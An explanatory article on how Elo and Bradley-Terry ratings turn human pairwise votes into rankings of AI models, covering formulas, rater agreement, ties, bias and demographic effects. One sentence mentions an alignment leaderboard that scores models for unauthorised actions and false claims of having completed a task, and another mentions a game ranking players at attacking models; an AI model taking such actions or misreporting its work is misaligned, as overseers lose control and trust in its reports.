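# Elo Ratings and Human Raters: Scoring the Raters, Ranking AI Outputs, and the Limits of Human Judgement

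## How Elo turns comparisons into ratings

The Elo rating system turns the results of many two-sided contests into one number for each competitor. The physicist Arpad Elo devised it for chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. AI developers have borrowed the method to rank models. A person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same request, usually from different models, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Elo's formula, or a similar one, then converts a few thousand or a few million of these pairwise comparisons into a ranking.

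Whether a high place in such a ranking is a sign that a model is well aligned depends first on what the ratings mean. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses a simpler definition, under which a model is aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless.

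### Why raters compare answers instead of marking them

A program can check the answer to a sum, but it has no answer key for a letter of condolence. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) turned to human raters in *Chatbot Arena* for this reason. They explain that it is very hard to write a program that grades open-ended answers, so evaluators typically resort to having people compare answers in pairs.

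Raters could instead give each answer a mark out of ten, but they do not share a scale. If a strict rater gives model X a 6 and a lenient rater gives model Y an 8, Y may have written the better answer or just had the more lenient rater. Averaging over many raters helps only if strict and lenient raters are spread evenly across both models, and one rater's standards may also drift over a long afternoon. In a pairwise comparison, the same rater judges both answers at the same moment, so strictness cancels out. A choice is also easy to ask for. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in Anthropic's follow-up paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human feedback to help most where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalise, and a preference between two replies fits that description well.

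Pairwise comparisons don't record how good either answer is. A rater who finds both answers dreadful can leave the same record as one who finds both excellent. The interface that Bai and colleagues built let raters say how strong their preference was, but the team used this only to drop the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Some projects also score answers individually. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of 30 models across several languages, has 8,640 of these direct assessments alongside its 21,690 pairwise comparisons.

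The number of pairs also grows quickly as models are added. Ten models make 45 pairs, and 427 models, the number on one public leaderboard in November 2026, make 90,951. Zheng and colleagues therefore wanted a method that didn't need data on every pair, could place a new model after relatively few trials, and would still rank all the models in a single order. Elo looked promising because it keeps one number per model instead of one per pair.

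### The expected score and the update

Elo's method alternates between a prediction and a correction. Let A and B be two competitors with ratings R_A and R_B. The expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and the expected score of B is 1 − E_A. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as one half, so strictly speaking the expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a tie. Most people just call it the win rate.

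The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to every competitor's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so the starting value is arbitrary. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a study of how Elo behaves when the competitors are AI models, started every model at 1400, while other projects start at 1000. The constant 400 sets the scale, so that a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

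Once the rater has chosen, A's rating moves to

R'_A = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

where S_A is the score A actually earned and K is the K-factor, the constant that sets how far one result moves a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose a model rated 1500 meets one rated 1600, with K = 32. The exponent is 100/400 = 0.25, and 10^0.25 is about 1.78, so the lower-rated model's expected score is 1/2.78, or 0.36. If the rater prefers its answer, its actual score is 1, so it gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20 points, and its opponent loses the same amount. Their ratings are now roughly 1520 and 1580, and the formula gives the lower-rated model a 42% chance next time. If the higher-rated model had won, it would have gained only 11.5 points from its opponent. A tie would have moved 4.5 points to the lower-rated model.

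Upsets move ratings further than expected results do, which pushes the ratings towards values that predict actual win rates. If the weaker model wins 36% of the time, as predicted, it gains 20.5 points in each of 36 comparisons out of a hundred and loses 11.5 in each of the other 64, so the totals cancel. If it wins more often than that, its rating climbs until the predicted win rate matches the actual one.

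K determines how quickly this happens. Boubdir and colleagues report that in chess it is usually 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. A novice may be improving from month to month, so it makes sense to give recent games more weight, but a large K also gives more weight to a lucky run.

### What a rating gap means

The expected-score formula converts any gap into a win rate:

| Rating gap | Win rate of the higher-rated competitor | Odds |
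|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 35 | 55% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |

It also runs backwards. A win rate of p corresponds to a gap of 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)). For instance, Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose model replies for an assistant, and found that raters preferred the company's own AI to the writers about 57% of the time. That is a lead of 49 points. (The team warned that the result need not carry over to real tasks.)

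Leads at the top of public rankings are often much smaller. Arena (2026) is a website where the public votes between AI answers. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led its text leaderboard with 1,527 points, and another Gemini model was second with 1,520. A seven-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%. The top 15 models were closer than their ranks suggest. The fifteenth was 34 points behind the leader, so in a direct contest raters should still prefer its answer about 45% of the time, counting ties as halves.

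A rating also means little apart from the competitors, raters and questions that produced it. In the second of Anthropic's two papers, Bai and colleagues measured models much like those of the year before, but the Elo scores were closer together. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models selected their words, and thought that a different mix of raters, or raters who had grown used to better models, might also have contributed. A score of 1200 in one study therefore has no particular relation to a score of 1200 in another.

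### The Bradley-Terry model

Behind Elo's formula lies a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength p, and says that i beats j with probability

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

In the Bradley-Terry model, competitor i beats competitor j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j), where p is a competitor's strength. A competitor with strength 2 therefore beats one with strength 1 two times in three. Writing each strength as p = 10^(R/400), where R is the competitor's rating, and dividing the numerator and denominator by p_i gives Elo's expected score, 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j - R_i)/400)). The two methods therefore make the same prediction from the same ratings.

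This shared formula makes the substantial assumption that a single number per competitor is enough. If A beats B at odds of 1.8 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, then A must beat C at about 3.2 to 1, because the odds multiply. The formula therefore cannot represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

Where the methods differ is in how they arrive at the ratings. Elo takes the comparisons one at a time and then forgets them. A Bradley-Terry fit takes all of them at once and looks for the ratings that make the observed results most probable, a procedure that statisticians call maximum likelihood. In symbols, it maximises the sum, over all comparisons, of

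S ln E + (1 − S) ln(1 − E)

When the ratings maximize the likelihood, every competitor's total actual score equals its total expected score. If A and B have met 100 times and A has won 64, the fit puts them 100 points apart, regardless of which games A won. The fit determines only the differences between ratings, so the analyst has to choose a value for one rating or for the average.

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how close Elo is to the Bradley-Terry fit. The derivative of the quantity above with respect to one competitor's rating is a constant times the sum of S − E over that competitor's comparisons. Elo's update adds K times S − E for a single comparison. Elo therefore takes steps to increase the same quantity that the Bradley-Terry fit maximizes, using one comparison at a time, with K setting the step size. Because K stays fixed, the ratings never fully settle, and the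 final numbers depend on the order of the votes.

This constant movement is useful in chess because players improve and decline, but most AI models stay the same once their developers have finished them. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the Arena website, gave this as one reason for moving from Elo updates to a Bradley-Terry fit in December 2023. The other was that LMSYS had the full record of every contest, so it didn't need a method that chess clubs around the world can apply separately. But models are not always fixed, since companies can change one without notice and keep its name. When LMSYS split its GPT-4 votes between the March and June 2023 versions, the March version rated 49 points higher, a win rate of 57%. Raters may have preferred the March version, but LMSYS also thought that the site's users might have changed over the summer, or that the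 March version, which had been retired, might have gained by never meeting the newer models.

Many published "Elo" tables are Bradley-Terry fits on the Elo scale. LMSYS still headed its column of scores "Arena Elo Rating" in the post that announced the change. Anthropic had already fitted the Elo scores in its papers to a table of win rates, and *PARIKSHA* reports Elo ratings fitted by maximum likelihood alongside ordinary Elo ratings. Arena describes the last step as multiplying the fitted coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000, and calls it "purely cosmetic". The step doesn't change the ranking, but a reader who wants to turn rating gaps into win rates needs to know the units of the coefficients. The multiplier is 400 if they are base-10 logarithms of strength, and 400/ln 10, or about 174, if they are natural logarithms. Bai and colleagues use 174.

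Elo in the original sense is still used. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) used it to rank conversations between a seeker and a supporter by how well the supporter made the seeker feel heard. The conversations were the competitors, and the arithmetic was unchanged. Each conversation started at 1,000 points, K was 32, and an AI judge, meaning a model that makes the comparisons in place of a person, made the 50,000 choices.

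### Ranking outputs and ranking raters

In all these cases, raters' choices are used to measure the outputs. The same mathematics can also measure the raters, because their votes contain evidence about them as well as about the outputs. A rater who picks the stronger and weaker models' answers equally often adds only noise to a ranking. One who reliably picks the weaker model's answer may have misread the instructions or may have unusual tastes.

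Liu and colleagues add a number for each rater to the win-rate formula, then estimate these numbers and the models' ratings together. Each rater's number is a rater score, an estimate of how reliable or discriminating that rater is. Rater scores always require a standard to measure the rater against. The standard can be a set of pairs whose better output is known in advance, or the ranking implied by all the raters' choices combined, and the two can conflict.

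A person can also have a rating for something other than judgement. RedTeam Arena, a game from the same team as the main website, uses an online version of the method to rank human players together with the AI models they play against and the phrases they aim for. A player's rating measures skill at attacking models, so it is neither an Elo rating from human raters nor an Elo rating of a human rater.

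### From chess to Arena

Chess organisations have used Elo's system for more than sixty years, but its use in AI evaluation is much more recent. In a December 2021 paper from Anthropic, Askell and colleagues had contractors chat with two models at once, with one reply from each at every turn. To keep the comparison fair, they randomised which model appeared on which side and slowed the faster model to match the slower one, so that speed would not reveal which model was which. From about 6,000 comparisons, they estimated an Elo score for each model.

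The scores rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but hardly changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. The team attributed this to the raters, who had only brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly, rather than concluding that the two largest models were equally capable. The experiment did not test this interpretation, but with any rating of this kind, two models can have the same Elo rating either because they are equally good or because the raters cannot tell them apart.

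By 2022 Anthropic was also using raters' choices to train its assistant, and it tracked successive versions by their Elo scores. Zheng and colleagues cited Anthropic's example when they opened Chatbot Arena to the public in spring 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes before learning the models' names. The first ranking, after about a week, covered nine models and was based on 4,700 votes. The open model Vicuna-13B led with 1169 points, 87 more than the next model. The ratings predicted the observed win rates fairly well. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the academic paper on the project, describes the same voting procedure and lists the Bradley-Terry model among its statistical tools.

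The site had over 130,000 votes by December 2023 and more than 3 million by April 2025. It became a company that spring, under the name LMArena. The ranking code that LMArena later released implemented the Bradley-Terry model and an extension of it, and the company said this code powered all of its leaderboards. On 28 January 2026 it shortened its name to Arena, saying it had outgrown the "LM" for language models. In an announcement about its revenue, Arena reported over 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users by the end of June 2026. The text leaderboard of November 2026 uses 9.2 million votes, about a ninth of that vote total. Most of the rest presumably belong to Arena's other leaderboards, such as those for images, video and code, or do not count towards a ranking.

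Arena now also publishes an alignment ranking. According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, it evaluates models for problems such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have completed a task. Several OpenAI models lead the preliminary version, but no OpenAI model is in the top fifteen of the 22 November text leaderboard, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

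## Choosing the question and the raters

Visitors to Arena's text leaderboard enter a prompt and vote for the better of two replies. Anyone can vote, and voters decide for themselves what "better" means. Other projects ask about accuracy and tone separately, or pay raters chosen for their age or expertise, and can rank the same models differently. The formulas that turn votes into ratings can only partly correct for these choices.

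### What to ask

Asking which answer is better overall leaves each rater to decide how much each quality matters. Suppose answer A deserves 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, while answer B deserves 5 and 8. A rater who gives accuracy 70% of the weight and clarity the rest values A at 6.8 and B at 5.9, and picks A. A rater who gives accuracy 30% values them at 5.2 and 7.1, and picks B. The final ratings reflect a mixture of weights that nobody set. That may suit a company whose customers weigh things as the raters do, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to know which model is more accurate.

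Naming a criterion removes much of this freedom. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study from Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants. Each participant talked to two models at once, then picked a winner or called a tie overall and on four criteria: task performance, communication style, fluidity (how smoothly the model adapted), and trust and safety. Of the 28 models, xAI's Grok 3 came second on task performance and eighth on communication style, and Mistral's Magistral Medium came second on fluidity and twelfth on trust and safety.

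A criterion helps only if raters can see the quality it names. HUMAINE's participants called a tie 10% of the time on the overall question and 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been similarly safe, or that safety is hard to judge in this kind of conversation. The second explanation probably accounts for many of the ties, because more than 70% of the conversations were requests for information, which rarely give a model the chance to do anything dangerous.

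Some projects publish a separate rating for each criterion. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), where experts compare research ideas from AI systems, one system had an Elo rating of 1,277 overall and between 1,168 and 1,236 on the individual criteria. But extra criteria mean more work per pair, and the answers may not be independent, because a rater who likes one reply may favour it on every criterion.

The other choice is between comparing answers and judging each on its own. One reason to prefer comparisons is that some raters are stricter than others, and another is that raters' standards can change over time. Arena gives its voters four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and "both are bad". The last is an absolute judgement that neither answer meets the voter's standard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May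 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. But Chen and colleagues found that verdicts from the same voter (or at least the same network address) grew harsher over time, and that people who arrived in 2024 were harsher on their first vote than people who had arrived in 2023. Harder questions and changes to the site did not explain the increase in harshness. Most likely, better models had raised everyone's expectations. An organiser who needs absolute scores, to learn whether any model is good enough to use, therefore can't compare scores from 2023 and 2024 without some correction, such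 as having people judge a few unchanged models again in each period.

### Ties, hidden names and screen position

Without a tie button, a rater who sees no difference has to guess. A 50-50 result could then mean that nobody can tell the answers apart, or that half the raters strongly prefer one and half the other. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. If raters find several options reasonable but may pick only one, their picks don't reveal which options they found reasonable, however many raters take part. The exception is a form with an option for every such case, for instance "maybe" for raters who could defend both yes and no.

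Forcing raters to pick a single answer can change a study's conclusions. Guerdan and colleagues used human labels to choose among eight AI judges. On a test of whether comments were toxic, one judge scored best against labels from people who had to pick one answer, and another scored best when people could mark every reasonable answer. The first judge was 30% less consistent with human decisions than the second.

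Ties also have drawbacks. A tired rater can choose a tie to avoid thinking, and a large share of ties moves the ratings closer together. The trend in "both are bad" votes would have this effect on any leaderboard that counts them as ties. Suppose the stronger of two models wins 65% of the decisive votes, and 15% of all votes are ordinary ties. If "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3% while those shares stay the same, the gap shrinks from 74 Elo points to 65, although neither model has changed.

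Hiding the models' names is less controversial. A voter who knows that one answer comes from a famous company may vote for the company. LMArena explained that this is why votes from the site's other modes, where visitors choose the models themselves, don't count towards any leaderboard. *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day contest held online and at a conference in San Francisco, also hid the names until after the vote. A regular user may still recognise a model's style, which matters most when somebody is trying to manipulate the vote.

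Randomly placing answers on the left or right reduces the bias from raters who favor one side. Suppose raters choose the left-hand answer 55% of the time when two answers are equally good. A model that always appeared on the left would be rated 35 Elo points above an equally good opponent. With random placement, each model gets the advantage about half the time, so the effect largely cancels.

Whether to let raters see differences in speed is a judgement call. Anthropic's early tests hid them, whereas HUMAINE's participants watched both replies appear in real time. If the aim is to find out which product people would rather use, speed should arguably count.

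### Why raters disagree

Suppose someone asks an AI model how to treat a small kitchen burn and gets two replies. One gives three short steps, and the other adds explanations and warning signs. Raters disagree about which is better, and their disagreement could have at least three causes.

One rater may have skimmed the long reply and missed a mistake in it, a careless error that would lead the rater to change the vote after a second look. Other raters may have read both replies carefully but understood the task differently, because nobody told them whether the person asking was standing at the sink or studying for a first-aid exam. Guerdan and colleagues divide such unclear questions into those where the item lacks context and those where a criterion, such as "toxic" or "helpful", isn't fully defined. Finally, raters may understand the task in the same way and still want different things.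 Asked which reply they would prefer for themselves, a nurse may choose the short one and an anxious parent the long one, and neither is wrong.

The causes respond differently to repetition and to better instructions:

| Cause of disagreement | The same rater sees the pair again | The organiser clarifies the question | The organiser collects more votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | The choice often changes | Little effect | The errors tend to cancel |
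| Unclear question | The choice may change | Disagreement shrinks | The result mixes several questions |
| Different values or needs | The choice usually stays | Disagreement remains | The size of each camp becomes clearer |

Careless error is the least harmful of these if it affects all models equally. Suppose a fifth of votes are random. A model that would win 64% of careful comparisons then wins about 61%, and its Elo lead falls from 100 points to 79. The order stays the same, and the organiser mainly needs more votes to detect it.

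A real difference in needs is harder to handle because an average can hide it completely and because it is easy to mistake for error. A method that scores raters by how often they agree with the majority will mark down careful raters in the minority along with those who clicked at random.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters make the same choice. It flatters raters who would often coincide by luck. The most common correction is Cohen's kappa:

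κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the raw agreement and P_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each option. Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts. Suppose two raters each judge two batches of 100 comparisons between models A and B, with no ties:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
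| Both prefer A | 40 | 75 |
| Both prefer B | 40 | 5 |
| Only the first rater prefers A | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second rater prefers A | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 74.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the second batch, each rater prefers A in 85 cases. Two raters who each chose A at random 85% of the time would agree on 74.5% of the pairs (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). The observed agreement of 80% is only a little higher.

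The raters were not necessarily worse in the second batch. Model A may simply be much better there, which leaves few close cases to test their judgement. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes this as a known weakness of kappa and points to an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.73 on the second batch. Since two standard coefficients can differ widely on the same 100 judgements, a coefficient is hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the share of each option.

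Ties also affect how often raters agree by chance. If 10% of votes are ties and the rest divide evenly, two raters voting at random agree about 42% of the time. With 65% ties, the rate on HUMAINE's safety question, they agree 48% of the time.

For more than two raters, James describes Fleiss' kappa, which requires the same number of raters for every item, and Krippendorff's alpha, which doesn't. Alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e. Here D_o measures how much the raters actually disagreed, and D_e how much they would disagree by chance alone. Alpha suits projects in which each rater sees only some of the items.

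Early studies found modest agreement between people rating AI outputs. In 2022, Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.26 if chance agreement was 50%. In 2023, the Chatbot Arena team found that human raters agreed on 81% of comparisons in which both picked a winner, and on 63% when ties counted as a third option.

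A more recent study appears to show much higher reliability. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students score 150 items on scales of 0-5, 0-10 and 0-100. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. It was 0.957 on the 0-5 scale, 0.941 on the 0-10 scale and 0.953 on the 0-100 scale.

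These appear to be figures for the average of all twelve raters, and averaging removes much of the individual variation. If R is the reliability of an average over k raters, then the reliability of one rater is

R / (k − (k − 1)R)

With R = 0.957 and k = 12, one rater's reliability is 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.57 on the 0-10 scale. The kind of task matters even more than the scale. On the 0-5 scale, one rater's reliability is about 0.79 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.43 for judging open-ended answers, which are closer to what people vote on in Arena. Each of these two estimates rests on just 25 items, and the raters were graduate students, who are probably more alike than members of the public. One person's opinion of an AI answer is a noisy measurement, even though a panel of twelve can be a good one.

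Arena can't easily calculate any of these figures from its ordinary votes. Each visitor brings a new question, so two people rarely judge the same pair of answers. Even when raters agree closely, they can still be wrong, because they may share a bias towards, say, longer answers.

### Elo against majority votes

If single judgements are noisy, an organiser needs a good way to combine them. *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri et al., 2023) tested Elo ratings against the usual way of labelling data, in which three people each answer a yes-or-no question about an item ("is this comment toxic?") and the majority decides.

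They ran the contest as a simulation so that they would know the right answers. They created 512 items with true scores drawn from a bell curve around 0, and counted an item as positive if its true score was above 0. Each of 100 simulated raters perceived the items slightly differently. To vote on an item, a rater checked whether its perceived score exceeded a personal threshold, such as how much rudeness counts as toxic. To compare two items, the rater chose the one with the higher perceived score, or called them equal if the scores were close. They ran Elo updates on randomly chosen pairs, starting every item at 0, and labelled an item positive if its rating finished above 0. They scored both methods with F1, which combines the share of positive items a method finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct, and equals 1 when every label is correct.

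Comparisons did better in most settings, especially when there were more of them than votes. Their advantage grew as the raters' thresholds moved further apart, as one would expect, because a comparison doesn't involve a threshold. When Narimanzadeh and colleagues instead varied how differently raters perceived the items, the two methods performed equally well for equal numbers of tasks, and comparisons did better only when there were more of them than votes. The main plot shows these effects on a scale from −0.2 to 0.2 in F1, so the advantage was probably no more than about 0.2 even in the favourable cases.

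The simulation also supports allowing ties. Accuracy improved as raters called items equal at larger perceived differences, up to 0.8 standard deviations, because ties draw the ratings of similar items together. Beyond that, raters called too many unequal items equal, and accuracy fell. When most raters held an irrelevant feature against an item, such as the race of the person in a profile photo, both methods reproduced the prejudice, though the majority vote exaggerated it more.

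This is useful evidence for comparisons but weaker evidence for Elo, because the team changed the question and the arithmetic together. A simple count of wins from the same comparisons might have done nearly as well. The same number of tasks also doesn't mean the same amount of work, because a comparison requires reading two items.

The team also collected real judgements by paying two people on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk to decide which conversation showed more disagreement in each of the 820 pairs that could be made from 41 Twitter conversations about climate change. It had no independent answers to check the 1,640 responses against, so it did not use them to test Elo against majority voting. It used them to study how many comparisons the method needs. That number grew roughly in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. Going from 100 items to 1,000 would therefore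 take about 15 times as many comparisons, while comparing every pair would take about 100 times as many.

### Volunteers, paid raters and experts

LMArena argued for open voting in a post introducing the company: "Since there's no payment or external incentive, votes come from intrinsic motivation." A volunteer who has asked a real question has a reason to read the answers and nothing to gain by rushing. The company added that about 70% of the prompts each month are new, which makes it hard for developers to prepare for them, and that its voters include experts "you can't hire through labeling firms".

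Two of its founders have also defended asking the public. According to ZDNet Korea, Ion Stoica recalled that the team had asked experts to rate, but almost all said they had no time. Anastasios Angelopoulos argued that a person can have a valuable opinion without a doctorate, and that the world is moving away from making experts the final judges of everything.

The weakness is that nobody knows exactly whom the votes represent. Arena's developers also concede in the article that their users would mostly be AI enthusiasts and researchers. Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, the notes to a podcast interview with Angelopoulos, put the share of users who work in software at 25%, far above their share of the population. Only half of the users were logged in. Hind (2025) argues more broadly in *Gaming the Arena* that rankings of this kind turn AI development into a competition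 for attention, in which companies chase small gains on a leaderboard instead of solving real problems.

Petrova and colleagues argue instead for recruited samples. An organiser who chooses the raters knows their ages and backgrounds, can include enough people from smaller groups, and can weight the results to match a census. The organiser can also require some effort. HUMAINE's participants had to exchange at least three messages with the models before judging them, and an AI monitor warned anyone who typed single words or pasted the same text repeatedly. Anyone who received three warnings was removed, which affected less than 1.6% of the sample.

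Prolific sells access to such samples and Arena's business depends on open voting, so neither is a neutral party. Paid raters may care more about finishing than about the answers, and people who join a paid research panel have selected themselves too. Recruiting raters also costs money. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour for a task that typically took 15 minutes, or £2.25 for each pair of models. Narimanzadeh and colleagues paid 20 US cents per comparison for a task of about a minute.

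Neither kind of pool is well suited to questions that only a specialist can answer. Health was the most common topic in HUMAINE, at 13% of conversations, and most participants presumably had no medical training. They could report whether an explanation was clear and reassuring, but they might have missed a wrong dose in a well-written answer. An organiser needs experts to catch such errors, as in *Ideation Arena*, but has to accept fewer votes, and the voters may share the habits of their profession. LMArena says experts already vote on its site, using prompts from their own work. That is plausible, but their votes only help with specialist questions if the site can separate them from everyone else's. The site was adding categories for fields such as medicine and law at the time of the interview.

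### When groups prefer different models

HUMAINE shows most clearly how much the choice of raters matters. Prolific recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain from 22 overlapping groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Participants chose their own topics and sent the same messages to both models, which kept the two conversations from diverging. They answered five questions about each of about 24,000 pairs, giving 119,890 judgements in total.

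Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model to turn these into a ranking. Their version gives each AI model an overall strength, plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. The final ranking averages the adjustments according to census data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models.

The rest of the ranking depended heavily on age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it came second and tenth. Older participants also declared ties more often, at 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest.

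Some of this movement must be luck, since many lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so luck should have shifted the rankings by roughly the same amount for all three ways of dividing the raters. Dividing them by age shifted the rankings about twice as far as either of the other two. The study covers only two countries, and it can't show whether education, income or gender would matter as much because it did not sample by them.

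*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports substantial differences between groups of Arena voters too, calculating how often two groups would prefer opposite models from the same pair.

When two groups of raters have opposing tastes, a model that neither group would choose can come first in their pooled ranking. Suppose half the raters are experienced programmers who want code without commentary, and half are beginners who want every line explained. Of three competing models, Terse gives only code, Thorough explains everything, and Middling adds a few remarks that annoy the experts and don't help the beginners much.

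Among the experts, Terse leads Middling by 100 Elo points and Thorough by 500. Among the beginners, Thorough leads Middling by 100 and Terse by 500. Suppose we pool the votes, with the same number from each group on every pair. Middling then wins 63% of the votes against Terse, the average of 36% from experts and 91% from beginners. By symmetry, it also wins 63% against Thorough, while Terse and Thorough split their votes evenly. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore puts Middling first by 96 points, even though each group ranks it second, 100 points behind its favorite.

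A compromise like this is sometimes reasonable, for instance if everyone has to use the same model, but raters here could have had different models. The result also depends on the share of raters who are experts. Terse ties with Middling in direct comparisons when that share is three quarters, and beats it when the share is larger.

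## Computing a ranking from the votes

Two analysts can use the same votes and the same win-rate formula and still publish different rankings. One may update Elo ratings after every vote, while the other fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. They may also count ties differently. Both methods put the models in a single order, even if raters prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Why the order of the votes matters

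Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000 points, with K = 32. Four raters compare them, and each model wins twice. A's rating depends on whose wins come first:

| | A wins the first two votes | B wins the first two votes |
|---|---|---|
| After vote 1 | 1,016.0 | 984.0 |
| After vote 2 | 1,030.5 | 969.5 |
| After vote 3 | 1,011.7 | 988.3 |
| After vote 4 | 994.7 | 1,005.3 |

B's rating is always 2,000 minus A's, so A finishes 11 points behind B in one case and 11 points ahead in the other. The model whose wins are more recent ranks higher. A Bradley-Terry fit rates the two equally in both cases because it uses only the win totals.

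Elo behaves this way because each update partly erases the earlier ones. With K = 32 and two evenly matched models, each new vote between them removes about 9% of the rating gap that earlier votes opened. A vote therefore loses half its effect after about 7 more votes, compared with about 15 when K = 16 and 240 when K = 1.

Such forgetting suits chess players, whose skill changes, but it wastes votes on a model that stays the same. If two equally good models are compared repeatedly with K = 32, the gap between their ratings keeps fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of roughly 76 points. A Bradley-Terry fit to 1,000 of those votes estimates the gap with a standard deviation of about 11 points.

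### What K and reshuffling can fix

In 2023, Boubdir and colleagues studied the problem by simulating 1,000 votes between two models with a known win probability, then computing Elo ratings with values of K from 1 to 64. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. When it won 51% or 55%, a single pass through the votes often put the wrong model ahead, especially with a large K. This is consistent with the figures above, since a model that wins 55% of its votes should lead by 35 points, and with K = 32 random variation would hide that lead about a third of the time.

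Their remedy was to shuffle the votes into at least 100 different orders, compute the ratings for each order and average them. Human votes on real models produced similar results. Flan-t5-xxl beat the smaller Flan-t5-xl 64% of the time and ranked higher under every setting. Dolly-v2-7b beat Dolly-v2-12b only 51% of the time, and their ratings became stable only with 100 orders and a fairly small K.

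These permutations are reshuffles of the same 1,000 votes. They remove the noise from the order of the votes but not the chance variation in the votes themselves. If a model's true win rate is 51%, it will lose a majority of 1,000 votes about one time in four, and every reshuffle will then have the same misleading total.

Reshuffling also can't correct for a K that is too small. In another simulation, A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A never met C. All three started at 1,400. With K = 1, the average over 100 orders wrongly ranked B (1,454) above A (1,434). B had gained points from C, but the updates were so small that A didn't gain enough of those points from B before the votes ran out. With K = 16, A led by 7 points, which is the correct gap for a 51% win rate.

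### Fitting all the votes at once

A Bradley-Terry fit has no K and no starting advantage. Suppose each pair among A, B and C has met ten times. A won seven against B and seven against C, and B won seven against C, so A has 14 wins out of 20, B has 10 and C has 6. The computer might begin with all three at 1,000, where the formula gives each ten expected wins. A has four more wins than expected and C has four fewer, so the computer raises A's rating and lowers C's. It then recalculates the expected wins and repeats the step until they match the actual wins. That happens with A at 1,100, B at 1,000 and C at 900. A's expected wins are then 6.4 against B and 7.6 against C, which add up to 14.

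Liu and colleagues give the reason why this procedure always ends in the same place. Once the analyst fixes one model's rating, and provided there are enough votes, the log-likelihood is a concave function of the others. It has a single peak at most, so any uphill path leads to it. (It may have no peak. A model that has won every vote would get an infinite rating.)

They also describe a case where the two methods disagree, using 4,321 early Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models, cast by 42 raters with at least 50 votes each. Direct contests between koala-13b and vicuna-7b were inconclusive, and the two had beaten stronger models equally often, but vicuna-7b had lost less often to both stronger and weaker models. The likelihood fit ranked vicuna-7b higher, as did a version that also estimated each rater's reliability. Sequential Elo ranked koala-13b higher because koala-13b had many wins against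 weak opponents.

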